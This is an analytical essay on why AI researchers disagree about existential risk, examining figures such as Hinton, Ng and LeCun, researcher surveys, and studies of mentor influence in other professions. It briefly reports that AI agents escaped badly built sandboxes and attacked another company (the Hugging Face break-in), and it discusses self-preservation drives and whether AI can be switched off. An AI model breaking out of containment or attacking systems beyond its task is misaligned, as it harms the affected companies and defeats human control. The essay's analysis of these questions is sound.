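Hinton's departure was also less of a sacrifice than his reply suggests. He told an oral history interviewer at the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left because he was old, and had used the opportunity to warn about AI. He had worked at Google half-time. A year later he said on a podcast that he had left so that he could talk freely at a conference, according to the transcript in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*. The reasons he has given since 2023 are compatible, but he was 75 and wanted to retire anyway, so he gave up less by speaking out than a 30-year-old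 would have.

Companies' requests to governments are better evidence about Ng's claim than Hinton's retirement is. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models, as Ng would predict. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, although the bill would have barely affected small competitors. A company that wanted rules that only large companies could afford to follow should have liked much of that bill. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government, so it may have preferred a different law.

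Elon Musk replied to Ng that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters", not from a startup in a garage. Rules for those clusters alone would have exempted most open-source developers, but not Meta, which was training large models and giving them away.

Ng and LeCun, the two best-known sceptics, disagree about whether fear of AI helps AI companies. Ng calls the fear "great PR". Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". They could both be right if fear attracts investors and repels the public. Ng would then have to show that companies gain more from the investors than they lose in public goodwill.

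### Ng's own interests

Ng has a financial interest in the debate too. DeepLearning.AI and Coursera sell courses in AI, and AI Fund starts AI companies. People are more likely to pay for a course on building AI if they expect the law to let them build it. A licensing system would hurt a new company with ten employees more than it would hurt Google. Free models also save new companies money.

But not all of his interests favour scepticism. Courses may sell better when people fear that AI will take their jobs. In April 2024 Ng joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, so if talk of extinction attracts money to Anthropic, Amazon gains from the talk that Ng ridicules. He also made his Mars remark two years before he founded DeepLearning.AI and three before AI Fund, so he can't have formed the view because of either business, though he was at Baidu then and Coursera was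 already selling courses.

Having an interest in a claim can make someone's word weaker evidence for it, but doesn't make the claim false or less likely. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a man who sells umbrellas tells you it will rain tomorrow. If he says this every day, you have learned nothing, and the chance of rain is still 30%. If he says it before 90% of wet days and 60% of dry ones, the chance rises to 39% (0.27 / 0.69). A forecaster with nothing to sell, who says it before 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones, would raise it to 79%.

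If Ng is right about the companies, we should give little weight to their executives' warnings and judge the risk by the other evidence, but we shouldn't conclude that the risk is one in 10 million. We should give equally little weight to reassurance from executives with a commercial interest. In October 2026 Jensen Huang called the warnings "made up", and his company, Nvidia, sells chips to the firms that a slowdown would hold back.

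We can't settle the question by discounting everyone with an interest, because that still leaves people on both sides. Russell has been a professor at Berkeley throughout. Meredith Whittaker is the president of the messaging app Signal and doesn't run an AI company. But in a post on X that Business Insider quotes, she made much the same claim as Ng, that big technology companies use talk of existential risk to promote their products.

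### LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun is the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who isn't worried about AI risk. He finished his doctorate in 1987 and then was Hinton's postdoc in Toronto. According to Facebook AI's *Yann LeCun*, he joined Bell Laboratories in 1988, New York University in 2003 and Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013.

His earliest clear statement on the subject came two months after that, when an interviewer asked him about the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day outpace ours. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun said he expected machines to rival people eventually. But he said that AI researchers had repeatedly thought they were on a motorway when they were in a car park, in thick fog, with a brick wall at the far end. He listed five earlier waves of excitement that had ended this way, including one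 about neural networks.

LeCun also pointed out that fast growth can look unlimited when it isn't. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts the same way but can't go above 1,000, they are almost equal after five years, at 32 and 31. After fifteen years they are at about 33,000 and 970. LeCun thought AI might be on the second kind of curve. He added that futurists have "an incentive to make bold predictions", so he was using the argument from interest almost ten years before the exchange between Ng and Hinton.

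This doesn't prove that his scepticism came before he joined Facebook, but two months isn't long for an employer to change someone's outlook, and he was drawing on decades of watching the field. The new job may also be why anyone asked him. Journalists interview people who have just got important posts, so first public statements tend to come after a new job even when the opinion is much older.

LeCun's tone has hardened a great deal. A few months later in 2014, answering questions from the public, he said dangerous machines were still very far off but called them "a problem we have to take very seriously". In a later session he said people would have to be "very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat (City A.M., *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*). In 2017 he still thought human-level machines were decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI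 Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). The models that alarmed Hinton and Bengio made him more dismissive. After ChatGPT he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends, *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*). He has also called existential fears "preposterous" (TIME, *Yann LeCun*).

Yann LeCun left Meta after twelve years to found AMI Labs, and he remained sceptical after the move. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that talk of existential danger partly serves to make companies look ethical, and that language models can't lead to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”* (2026). Two weeks later, Forlini reported in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) that LeCun wasn't worried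 "at all" about extinction and was more afraid of regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep others out.

He told Forlini that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly built sandboxes, the sealed-off systems meant to contain them. He is right that the sandboxes were badly built, but nobody had asked the agents to attack another company.

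If Meta had been keeping LeCun from voicing worries about AI risk, he should have voiced them by now, and he hasn't. It's harder to rule out self-interest, because both jobs gave him a reason to be sceptical of the risk. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from limits on open models. His company, AMI Labs, builds world models, which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world. It needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end, as LeCun argues in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He was raising $1 billion for the company when he warned that its rivals faced a "big bubble explosion" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). However, TIME reported him predicting the dead end while he was still at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. He therefore held this opinion before he founded a company that depends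 on it, and at a time when it was awkward for his employer.

### Why the order of events proves little

People choose jobs that suit their views, as LeCun did with AMI Labs and Sutskever with SSI. They also leave jobs that no longer suit them. If 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried about extinction and 15 of those resign, the worried share of the staff falls from 30% to about 18%. A visitor might conclude that working there makes people less worried, although nobody has changed their mind.

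The models also improved over the same period for everyone, including people who didn't change jobs. Suppose Priya joins a frontier lab in 2022, and her estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 15% by 2024. If similar researchers who stayed at their universities went from 5% to 12% over the same two years, the new job can explain only about 3 of her 10 points. Even those 3 may not be due to the job, because she may have joined the lab after being more impressed by the early models than her colleagues were.

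When ChatGPT came out, Hinton was at Google, Bengio was at a university and LeCun was at Meta. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, and LeCun didn't. Working for a big technology company therefore doesn't explain why their views differed, though a rough comparison of three people can't rule out that it matters for others.

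## Surveys of AI researchers

About half of the AI researchers who answered a survey in December 2024 put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10% or more. Surveys have found few clear differences between academics and industry staff, even though they reach thousands of people and should be better for comparing employers than interviews with a few famous teachers and students. This is partly because some of the groups are tiny. None of the surveys below reports results by doctoral supervisor.

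### How many researchers worry

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues received 2,778 responses to the October 2023 survey, which they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some people gave very high answers.

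The next round appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the answers date from December 2024. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. On the same question about extinction or disempowerment, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

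Opinions changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If that had been 49%, the median would have been below 10%.

A bigger problem is that nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to an earlier round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. Senior researchers disagree about the risk, with Hinton and Bengio more worried than LeCun, so it isn't clear whether a shortage of them would raise or lower the level of concern the survey reports. A shortage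 of people who don't care about the subject would clearly raise it.

The AI Impacts survey could overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. For example, if only 30% of those invited would have put the risk at 10% or more, and 17% of them replied compared with 7% of the others, the overall response rate would still be 10%, but 51% of respondents would have put the risk at 10% or more. Grace and colleagues checked for this sort of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias from traits they could look up less likely, but they could not check the opinions of people who never replied.

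An extreme case is the audience at a public Harvard event on AI existential risk, who answered nearly the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. They weren't all AI researchers and they answered more than two years later, but they had also chosen to attend.

Many researchers are both optimistic about AI and worried about extinction. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought that very advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most pessimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

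Like Maria and Tom, who agreed on a 10% risk but disagreed about whether to keep building, researchers who worry about AI don't all want to slow down. In the 2024 round, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower. Even if everyone who chose slower was among the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more, a third of that group would still have preferred the current speed or a faster one.

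These answers predate the Hugging Face break-in by a year and a half. After the break-in, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. With 103 people, chance alone can move such a figure by about 10 points either way, so it doesn't conflict with the 51% in the much larger survey. Nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Together, these shares are well above the 34% who chose slower in 2024, but the question and the sample were different.

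In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% of respondents chose malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years, and most were not mainly afraid of a machine escaping control. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of them expected AGI to need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% thought AGI already existed.

### How much the wording matters

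The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, it gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. They should be close together, because an occupation such as surgeon is made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do the job. Grace and colleagues assigned many questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people asked. The gap remained in 2024, when the dates were 2042 and 2098.

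Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider a truck driver, a surgeon, a shop assistant and an AI researcher, and name the job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

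Even for the same question about tasks, the answer format changed the results. People asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by certain years, such as 20 years from now, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. A teacher and a student could therefore appear to disagree by more than a decade because an interviewer phrased the question differently.

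Wording also affects who counts as worried about extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers about their values and their hopes for the technology. The team published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in 2025. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that their survey of more than 4,000 researchers is probably the largest ever. In response to an open question about their worries, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

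Karanam, a member of the UCL team, wrote about this finding in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The subtitle goes too far. People asked what worries them often name likely problems, even when they think something much worse is possible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is already here.

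In 2024, 83% of AI Impacts respondents considered AI helping to spread false information a substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL result shows that few researchers think of extinction first, though many AI Impacts respondents considered it possible when asked.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 risks and choose the three that concerned them most over the next five years. Relying too much on AI ranked 20th in severity but eighth among the top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, still got only 26.8%.

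### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. He took common objections to worrying about AI from interviews with experts and turned them into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

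Field found that people who expect future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. They tend to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People who hold the other view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", think future systems will be more like a new species than like software, expect them to develop a drive for self-preservation, and want more caution.

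Li and Ng, who compare AI to electricity and hammers, fit the first view well, and Hinton and Bengio fit the second. Karpathy fits neither, because he expects people to lose control gradually even if every AI system is working for its owner.

Field's "two world views" are sets of correlated beliefs and don't divide researchers into two separate camps. He linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Even height and weight, which are more closely correlated, don't sort people into two types. His figures also show a lot of overlap. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

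### Whether knowing the arguments makes people worry

Field also asked respondents how well they knew various technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the name for the idea behind Hinton's and Bengio's arguments about subgoals and self-preservation. In Field's table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (His abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) A third of respondents knew no more than the name of the alignment problem.

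The least worried people knew the least about AI safety concepts. Field concludes that people communicating AI safety should start with the basics, which assumes that learning the arguments makes people worry. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, while people who think it is nonsense have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

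How Field recruited respondents adds to the problem. He found most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, so they knew the terms and were worried about AI risk. In a small survey, a handful of such people can produce a correlation even if there is none among the other respondents. Field could check this by repeating the analysis without them.

People in the earlier sections show that someone can know the arguments without worrying. Bengio understood Russell's book four years before he became alarmed, and Ng still calls extinction science fiction after discussing it with Hinton and Bengio.

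Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each person one of four passages. Three were warnings, by Russell, Bill Joy (a computer scientist) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (a former OpenAI researcher), and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. People rated the nine statements before and after reading. Because the assignment was random, a larger change among readers of a warning than among readers of the WIRED article would be evidence that the warning's arguments had persuaded them. But with 111 people in the survey, only about 28 read each passage, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Field bases his advice about explaining the basics on the correlation, not on this experiment.

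### Differences between employers and places of training

Field's results by type of job are the most direct evidence on whether employers influence views on AI risk. The table shows average ratings for five of the statements, on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
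| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Field's percentages for each type of job are only possible if 86 of the 111 people answered that question, which gives 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. With groups of 57 and 14, averages can easily differ by 0.6 or 0.8 points by chance. The largest difference between academics and industry on any of the nine statements is 0.43. So Field found no clear difference between them, but he could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

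Safety researchers rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" 1.7 points lower than academics did, and chance would explain a gap of only about one point. But this is weak evidence about the influence of employers, since people usually go into AI safety because they are worried.

The safety researchers differed from the others much more on whether people could still turn off advanced AI than on whether it will develop a drive for self-preservation, where there was no clear difference. If this holds in a larger survey, the main disagreement may be about how well people can control AI, and less about what goals it will develop.

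"Industry" in Field's survey also covers people working anywhere from a frontier lab to a small company that predicts customer orders. Frontier labs publish fewer conference papers than they used to, so their staff are hard to reach through those papers. AI Impacts thinks these staff are probably under-represented in its survey, according to Portfolio. In another survey, of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 67% were academics, The Decoder reports.

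*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) compares the views of academics and frontier lab staff, using interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and universities such as Berkeley and Stanford. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so many people in both groups must have been worried about it. The difference between the groups could come from what lab staff see at work or from which researchers end up at labs.

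The UCL team compared researchers in industry and academia on a question about copyright. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and even more likely to insist on the creator's permission. Even the gap between industry researchers and the public is modest. If 400 of the respondents worked in industry, chance could move their figure by about four points either way. Their employers also have a direct financial stake in this question.

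In the UCL survey, respondents who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed because they came to expect human-level AI soon, but many other researchers evidently look forward to it.

Where people trained makes a large difference, at least to their forecasts. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than people with one from North America. In 2016 the forecasts were 30 years and 74 years respectively. These forecasts are about when machines will match people, not whether they will be dangerous, and most people get their undergraduate degree before they have a doctoral supervisor. Still, the gap suggests that some differences in outlook predate the doctorate, and a study that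 ignored them might overestimate supervisors' influence.

A researcher's subfield seems to matter less. When AI Impacts added four conferences and journals to its survey's original two in 2023, respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original ones.

### A survey that would test lineage

Researchers could test the effect of lineage by adding a question to such a survey that asks who formally supervised or co-supervised each respondent's doctorate, and in what years. A second question could ask who else influenced their view of AI risk, since Bengio would name Russell and perhaps Hinton, neither of whom supervised him. Everyone, including the supervisors, would answer the same questions about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, what to do about it and whether to keep building AI.

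The analysis would compare pairs of researchers. Say that two people agree if both put the risk at 10% or more, or both put it lower. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% gave 10% or more, so two people picked at random would agree about half the time. The question is how much more often people agree if they share a supervisor or an employer. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

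| | Different employers | Same employer |
|---|---|---|
| Different supervisors | 50% agree | 60% agree |
| Same supervisor | 54% agree | 64% agree |

In this example, sharing an employer adds 10 points and sharing a supervisor adds 4, so careers would matter more. To check whether the 4 points could be luck, analysts could shuffle the supervisors' names a thousand times among people with the same kind of job, the same specialism and a similar graduation year, and measure the agreement each time. If only 10 shuffles produced as much agreement as the real names, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The analysts should also repeat the test without matching people by job, so that they don't miss influence that came through students' careers.

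A 10% response rate would leave too few complete pairs for the test. If people reply independently, both members of a pair will reply only 1% of the time. A supervisor with 10 former students has 45 pairs of students, so on average less than one pair per supervisor would be complete. It would be better to choose 200 supervisors with a range of views on AI risk and work hard to reach all their students. Four replies from each supervisor's students would give six pairs per supervisor, or 1,200 in total.

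To separate influence from selection, researchers would have to survey students before they join a group and again when they finish. If students agree with their supervisors 60% of the time in both surveys, the supervisors probably haven't changed many minds. A rise from 50% to 60% could come from the supervisors' influence or from something that affected everyone, such as an impressive new model. To tell these apart, researchers would also need to check whether students moved more toward their own supervisor's views than toward those of other supervisors.

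The survey would also need unusually strict confidentiality. Even without a name, colleagues could probably identify a respondent who did a doctorate with Li and now works on pre-training at Anthropic. People who could lose a job or a reference may not answer honestly if colleagues can identify them.

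## Studies of supervisors' influence in other professions

Leading American economists' opinions on policy are related to where they work now, but apparently not to where they did their doctorates. Economists are a useful comparison because a panel of them has answered policy questions under their own names since 2011, so researchers can match each person's answers to their training, employer and coauthors. The surveys of AI researchers don't allow this.

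### Looking for camps among economists

The University of Chicago's business school runs the panel. The school picked senior professors from seven top economics departments and aimed for a mix of ages, specialisms and political leanings. The panellists say whether they agree with statements about topics such as the minimum wage, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the first 80 questions. Only 6% of answers opposed the prevailing view, and on 32 questions none did. About a quarter of answers were "uncertain", so the economists agreed less than the 6% suggests. They agreed most on subjects that economists had studied a lot. Questions with a large academic literature got about 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers and 8 points fewer opposing ones than questions with no literature.

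People have long associated Chicago and Stanford with free markets, and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley with government intervention. If professors pass such views on to their students, two economists with doctorates from the same university should tend to agree. Gordon and Dahl calculated the correlation between the answers of 820 pairs of economists on a panel, after allowing for how the whole panel had answered each question. The average correlation was 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. Having trained in the same doctoral programme raised it by less than 0.01, and so did working at the same university. Chance could easily produce differences that small. Gordon and Dahl also tried several clustering methods, which sort people into groups with similar answers, and found no opposing camps.

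Panellists' confidence did differ by where they trained. Those with Chicago doctorates rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than those with Berkeley doctorates, and MIT graduates rated theirs 1.3 points higher than the Berkeley group. Chicago and MIT may teach people to be sure of themselves, or may attract people who already are.

### How the same panel showed an ideology

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, returned to the panel after it had answered nearly 200 questions. They used principal components analysis to find answers that tend to go together. Economists who thought school vouchers improve education, for example, were also more likely to think laws against reselling tickets hurt consumers, and less likely to think the 2009 bailouts of carmakers did any good. The answers fitted a scale from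 support for free markets to support for government intervention.

This scale accounted for only 10 to 12% of the variation in the answers. But when Van Gunten and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the economists 1,000 times, they found no scale that accounted for as much in any of the shuffled sets.

Economists on a panel can agree on most questions and still be divided by ideology. Suppose ten economists answer ten questions, agreeing unanimously on seven, with two people dissenting on each of the other three. Six of the 100 answers are then dissents, the same 6% that Gordon and Dahl found, whoever dissents. The disagreements are probably random if different people dissent each time, but probably ideological if the same two dissent on the minimum wage, bailouts and school vouchers.

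Gordon and Dahl looked for patterns in who dissented, but their tests could easily miss this one. Clustering works best when people form separate groups with few in between, and most of the economists' opinions fell somewhere in the middle. Similarly, a town can have rich and poor residents without two separate groups, because most incomes fall between the extremes.

Their test of shared employers had a similar weakness. It treated an economist at Harvard and one at MIT as working in different places, although the two departments lean the same way. Van Gunten and colleagues instead sorted the seven departments into the two groups economists call "saltwater" (Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley) and "freshwater" (Chicago, Stanford and Yale). Saltwater professors favoured intervention more than freshwater ones. The gap was nearly as large as the one between economists with right-wing political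 ties and economists with none.

The two papers agree about training, though. Economists with saltwater doctorates favoured free markets slightly more than the others did, but the difference could be due to chance.

Van Gunten and colleagues also found that economists who write papers with the same people tend to have similar opinions. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of coauthors two economists share by the number of different coauthors they have between them. If each has ten coauthors and they share two, the overlap is 2 out of 18, or 11%. In their fullest analysis, an 11% overlap brings two economists' opinions closer by about two thirds as much as being in the same group of departments does. This result is less solid than the one about employers, because it is statistically significant by the usual two-sided test only if the analysis also allows for how often the pair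 write with other panellists.

Economists probably choose like-minded colleagues and coauthors, and working together may then reinforce their opinions. Van Gunten and colleagues suggest both processes but don't try to separate their effects. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2017) predicted economists' politics from the phrases in their papers and found that people with similar predicted politics tend to work in the same fields and departments and use the same methods. We would expect this if economists choose workplaces that suit them, but colleagues could also have influenced one another after they arrived.

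The panel covers only a small elite that the organisers chose partly for its political variety. But Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, found a similar ideological pattern in a representative survey, where agreement was also fairly high.

### What the economists can tell us about AI

The lack of a link between opinions and doctoral training is evidence against a strong influence of supervisors on their students' opinions, but the evidence is limited because the study recorded departments rather than supervisors. Jordan and Russell, for example, are both at Berkeley and disagree about extinction. If each had passed on his view to his students, a study that recorded only "Berkeley" would average the two groups' views and might find no link. Van Gunten and colleagues also analysed only 47 economists, too few to rule out a modest effect.

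The economists' teachers, however, had far more opinions to pass on. Economists were arguing about the minimum wage and the proper role of government long before any of the panellists started a doctorate. When Ng finished his in 2003 and Li hers in 2005, few professors of machine learning had given much thought to an AI catastrophe, so their students were unlikely to inherit an opinion about it from them.

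The link with current employers is harder to apply to AI. The panellists are all senior professors, and moving from Chicago to Harvard changes a professor's job much less than moving to a frontier lab. An AI researcher who makes that move gets new colleagues, shares in the company and access to unreleased models all at once. So employers might matter more in AI than in economics, but it would also be harder to tell which part of the job made the difference.

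Economists also agree most where they have the most evidence. Nobody has observed an AI system that people permanently lost control of, so AI researchers rely much more on judgement when they estimate the risk. That leaves more room for their teachers, colleagues, temperament and chance reading to influence them.

### What students take from their supervisors

Researchers can share a method but hold different opinions, as Ng and Russell do. Large studies of supervisors mostly measure methods, topics and success, because these can be traced through papers and prizes, while few scientists publish their opinions about policy.

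*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 life scientists who had trained under both a doctoral supervisor and a postdoctoral host. It used software to compare the wording of the scientists' abstracts with their mentors', excluding papers they wrote together. Scientists were more likely to stay in academic research if their two mentors' work differed and their own work resembled both. For example, someone might learn to record brain activity in one group and to build statistical models in another, then combine the two.

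The postdoctoral host mattered more than the doctoral supervisor. The odds that a postdoc would stay in research rose by about 9% for each additional person the host trained per decade. If the same is true in AI, a study that counts only doctoral supervisors would miss some important relationships, such as Bengio's year with Jordan.

But Liénard and colleagues counted people as staying in research only if they later trained a graduate student or postdoc. A person who left for Google soon after a two-month postdoc, as Sutskever did, would probably count as having dropped out. We can therefore learn little from their results about the many AI researchers who go into industry early.

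Combining different mentors may be risky in more mathematical subjects. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi asked whether good mentors make their students successful or attract students who would have succeeded anyway. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), they used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They put mentors into groups of six whose careers were similar up to the year one of them won a major prize, so students had no obvious reason to prefer the future winner before then. They then compared the students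 of the mentors in each group, counting the winner's students only if they had graduated before the prize.

The future winners' students were about five times as likely to win prizes, and about twice as likely after further adjustments. Both sets of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that they were equally promising when they graduated. The comparison still isn't as good as random assignment, because students may recognize an exceptional scientist before a prize committee does.

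The most successful students worked on topics unlike their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with the mentor. According to Ma and colleagues, going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which cuts the odds to about a fifth. A 10% chance, for example, would fall to about 2.4%. This doesn't prove that independence causes success, since the most able students may also be the ones who feel free to work independently.

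Computer science wasn't one of the four fields, but several students in these AI families also moved on from their supervisors' topics. Goodfellow, for example, went from neural networks for images to security and then to fusion. In a field where the main topics change within a few years, researchers have to change topics whether or not it helps them win prizes.

We can't tell from any of this whether the students kept their supervisors' opinions. A student may keep the outlook associated with a topic after leaving it, or come to fear where the research leads while still working on it. Using a method may also make some dangers easier to see. For example, someone who has spent years designing rewards has probably watched a program earn one in a way that nobody wanted.

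### Students who didn't choose their instructors

Ma and colleagues say that nobody could assign students to mentors at random, because it might harm their careers. Yale Law School does assign its new students to first-term instructors at random, and *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2009) used this to test whether teachers change their students' values. Some instructors emphasised traditional economic ideas, and others ideas from the humanities. Because the students hadn't chosen their instructors, the two groups of students should have differed only by chance at the start.

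The students played games in which they divided money between themselves and another person, and the amount the other person received for each dollar given up varied. Suppose you have $10, and every dollar you give up becomes $3 for the other person. If you want the largest total, you give away everything, and the other person gets $30. If you want equal shares, you give up $2.50, and you each end up with $7.50. If every dollar you give up becomes only 50 cents, someone who wants the largest total keeps the whole $10, while someone who wants equal shares gives up $6.67 and leaves each person with $3.33. By changing this rate, researchers can distinguish a student who cares about the total from one who cares about equality.

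Students with economics-minded instructors cared more about the total and gave more weight to their own share, while students with humanities-minded instructors cared more about equality. This is evidence of influence rather than selection.

Doctoral supervisors could have a similar influence on AI researchers, and they have years rather than one term to exert it. But Fisman and colleagues measured students' values, not their predictions. Values strongly affect what someone thinks governments should do about AI, or whether they will keep building it. They matter much less to someone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which is a question of fact, though a very uncertain one. The law instructors also taught these ideas as part of the course, whereas Hinton's students came to learn about neural networks rather than their dangers.

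### Law clerks and judges

Junior people can also influence senior ones. Justices of the US Supreme Court each employ about four clerks, mostly recent law graduates, who work for a year drafting opinions and discussing cases. An early study, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, used the party loyalties of 532 former clerks to estimate how much clerks affected the justices' votes. It put their effect at about a third as large as that of the justice's own ideology.

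Clerks' influence on justices is hard to measure because justices choose their clerks. A justice who is becoming more conservative may therefore hire more conservative clerks. Someone who compared the clerks' politics with the justice's votes would then wrongly attribute to the clerks a change that had started before they arrived.

In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) separated clerks' influence from justices' tendency to hire clerks who share their views. They relied on the fact that justices usually hire clerks one or two terms in advance. Clerks who started in July 2015, for instance, were probably hired in 2014, so the choice reflected the justice's views then. If the justice's votes shifted toward the new clerks' politics in the term they arrived, by more than any steady trend would explain, the clerks probably contributed to the shift. The method assumes that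 justices don't foresee changes in their own views and hire to match.

They measured the clerks' politics from their political donations and compared them with the justices' votes from 1960 to 2009. When a justice's clerks were one standard deviation more conservative (a typical difference between clerks), the justice's share of conservative votes rose by about 1 percentage point. A simpler analysis that ignored the timing gave 1.7 points. The estimates may differ because justices hired clerks who matched their changing views, but both are rough, so the difference could also be due to chance.

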